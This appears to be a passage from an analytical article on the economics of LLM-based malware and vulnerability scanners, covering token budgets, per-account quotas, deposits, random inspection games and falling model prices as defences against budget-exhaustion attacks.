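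Scanners that look for accidental security flaws usually cost more, because they have to work out how an attacker could exploit the code. The tool in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) costs an average of 8.9 cents per npm package. *Shuttle* (2026) reports $4.92 per run for a scanner of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured an average of $172.77 per project for RepoAudit, which took more than 13 hours on one project.

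### Does a larger budget find more?

The best evidence that a larger token budget helps comes from hacking tasks rather than malware scanning. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, at an average cost of about $10. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

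If malware detection followed this pattern, raising the cap would make the service find less malware under attack. In the worked example, detection rises from 80% at $1 to 95% at $5, or about 6.5 points per doubling. Raising the cap from $1 to $2 would increase detection to 86.5% but lower coverage from 75% to 50%, so the service would find 43% of the malware instead of 60%. A $0.50 cap, just enough for an ordinary file, would let it scan every file and find about 73.5% of the malware.

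The pattern may not carry over to scanning, though. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, and does little when feedback is weak. A hacking agent can tell when it has broken in. A scanning agent can sometimes confirm that a program steals passwords by running it in a sandbox, but no similar test confirms that a program is harmless.

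Larger budgets also help less when an agent is on the wrong track. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took ten security flaws that six AI agents had all failed to find within 20 minutes and $5. They raised the limits to an hour and $50 and added two newer models. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, and 5 of those finished within the old limits. Model providers' safeguards blocked another 21 attempts. In one failed attempt, the agent spent $27.62 testing wrong theories. These flaws were unusually hard, so a larger budget might help more with typical ones.

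An agent's design can matter more than its budget. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave three agents that used the same model the same ten tasks, each of which was to find an input that crashes a program. One agent solved all ten for $8.58 in total, while another solved five for $49.34. In *RealVuln* (2026), the scanner with the best detection score was also the cheapest of the scanners that weren't free.

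A scanner can also use more compute by scanning the same code several times. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model look for defects in short programs and used hidden tests to establish which programs were faulty. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program, eight would have caught about 60%, so the readings must have caught many of the same programs.

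The eight readings also flagged 16% of the correct programs. By comparison, adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the number of faulty programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms, but it required almost no extra computation.

*Shuttle*'s scanner gained less from repetition because it found more the first time. One run found an average of 70.3% of the known flaws per project, and three runs together found 78.9%. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares results across five identical scans. Of 158 known flaws that models found at least once, they found 134 in all five scans. Of 161 other reports, only 22 appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. Some of these other reports may be real flaws, but a person would have to check them.

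Voting can reduce this noise by keeping the answer that most runs agree on, but *VulnLLM-R* (2025) found little or no further gain beyond 4 to 16 queries.

Giving the model more surrounding code can make its answers worse. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), adding related functions roughly doubled the cost and lowered GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.945 to as low as 0.800. The score accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms.

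### Making attackers pay

A rate limit makes it more expensive to exhaust the budget because the attacker needs more accounts. In the worked example, the ordinary files leave $500 of the daily budget. An attacker needs 100 accounts to use that up if each has a $5 quota, and 500 if each has a $1 quota. If an account costs 10 cents to open, 500 accounts cost $50, which the attacker pays only once because the same accounts can be reused every day until the operator suspends them.

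An honest newcomer with two ordinary files fits within the $1 quota, but one moving 40 existing packages to the registry would need 20 days. The operator can let people request a larger quota. Handling these requests takes some staff time, but they should be rare.

Operators can use account reputation to give small quotas only to accounts without a good record. An attacker then has to build up each account, perhaps by publishing harmless packages for a month, or steal established ones. A good reputation should raise a file's scanning budget but not exempt it from scanning, since malware from a stolen, trusted account can do the most damage.

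Newcomers get slower scans under this system. If scans that use a lot of computing also lower an account's reputation, as in PD3F, the system also disadvantages developers of complicated software. It would be fairer to lower only their priority and promise a full scan within a set time, such as three days. An attacker who opens enough accounts can make that deadline impossible to meet, so the operator may still need to limit the total computing spent on new accounts.

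A deposit that submitters lose only for uploading malware would deter some malware authors, but it wouldn't stop exhaustion attacks, because a harmless file can still use up the cap. To deter those attacks, the operator would have to keep the deposit whenever a scan uses a lot of resources, which would penalize honest developers of complicated packages. A person could review disputed cases, but heavy resource use is weak evidence of bad intent.

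Charging the submitter for the actual cost is simpler. At $5 per hostile file, the attack in the example would cost the attacker $5,000 a day, unless they paid with stolen cards. But many people publish free software as volunteers, and even a small fee excludes those who can't pay online. An operator could keep a slow, free queue, so that honest newcomers could wait instead of paying, and charge only for faster scans or unusually large budgets.

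None of this helps when there is nobody to charge. An email scanner can't bill the sender, and an agent that reads a web page can't bill the page's author.

An operator can also reserve deep scans for files that attackers can't easily submit. In a live test, Wyss and colleagues scanned only updates to packages with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, which account for 98.4% of all npm downloads. This reduced the number of updates from 1.1 million to 29,880. They then dropped updates that changed no code or were too large for the model, which left 7,661, or about 90 a day. An attacker would have to take over a popular package to waste this scanner's budget, and would probably rather use that package to spread malware.

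Less popular packages, including nearly all packages by newcomers, get no deep scan, which leaves their users at greater risk. A lightweight scan of these packages would reduce that risk and catch some of the malicious packages that imitate popular ones, which usually start with few downloads.

### Random deep inspection

An operator that can't inspect every file deeply can at least stop attackers from predicting which ones it will inspect. Game theorists study such problems as inspection games. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced these games in the early 1960s with a view to monitoring Cold War arms control agreements.

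In the simplest inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and the other party decides whether to break the rules. Everyone would break the rules if the inspector never inspected, but nobody would if the inspector always did, and the inspections would then be wasted. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random, so some inspections and some violations always occur.

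Suppose an attacker gains G if malware gets through and loses L if the scanner catches it. The operator inspects a share p of files, and an inspection detects malware with probability d. The attack stops being profitable when

p ≥ G / (d × (G + L))

With G = $1,000 and d = 95%, inspecting about 10.5% of files deters an attacker who would lose an established account worth $9,000. An attacker with a throwaway account worth $1 would profit even if the operator inspected every file, because 5% of the malware would still get through.

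von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has only m inspections for n time periods. The other side can see each inspection, and an inspection always detects a violation in the same period. If an attacker plans one violation worth 1 and pays a penalty b when caught, the expected gain when both sides play optimally is

gain = C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)]

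Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With three inspections in ten periods and no penalty, the attacker's expected gain is 0.70, the chance of avoiding inspection. A penalty equal to the gain from a successful attack lowers the expected gain to 0.48, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 0.03.

von Stengel also shows that the inspector does better by committing to a random schedule in advance, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A registry could similarly publish its inspection rate while keeping the selection of files secret.

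These games model people who want to avoid inspection, whereas an attacker trying to exhaust a scanner wants to be inspected. Random selection limits how much of the budget each hostile file uses on average, but it doesn't add capacity. The 25% coverage in the worked example already comes from random selection. Random selection can also deter attackers, but only if they have something to lose, such as a good reputation or a deposit.

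Newcomers have the least to lose, so the formula implies that the operator should inspect them most often, which would expose them to more false alarms and delays. If every new package waits a few hours before publication anyway, the operator can inspect packages during that time, and honest newcomers lose little by being selected.

### Falling model prices

Reading npm's reduced updates costs about $5,600 a day with GPT-4 Turbo but only about $114 with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input price is 50 times lower. A large registry can therefore afford a brief scan of every update. Long investigations by agents are also getting cheaper, but the price depends heavily on the model. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI estimates from July 2026 of about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models differ in ability, so the cheaper run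 may not be a substitute.

In the worked example, if prices fell to a quarter of their current level, scanning every file as deeply as the old $5 cap allowed would cost $1,500 instead of $6,000, and the service could afford to scan them all. To push coverage back down to 25%, the attacker would have to upload 4,600 hostile files a day instead of 1,000. Lower prices therefore help the operator, but they don't change how many times more a hostile file costs to scan than an ordinary one. They also make it cheaper for the attacker to generate hostile files with AI.

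The problem would largely disappear if detection stopped improving beyond a certain budget and the operator could afford to spend that much on every file an attacker could submit. That may soon be realistic for simple scans of small files. For deep scans, the useful budget may keep growing, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, and malware authors can write code that takes longer to understand. Lower prices would then keep raising the cap an operator can afford, but the operator would still need quotas to stop hostile files from using up the budget.
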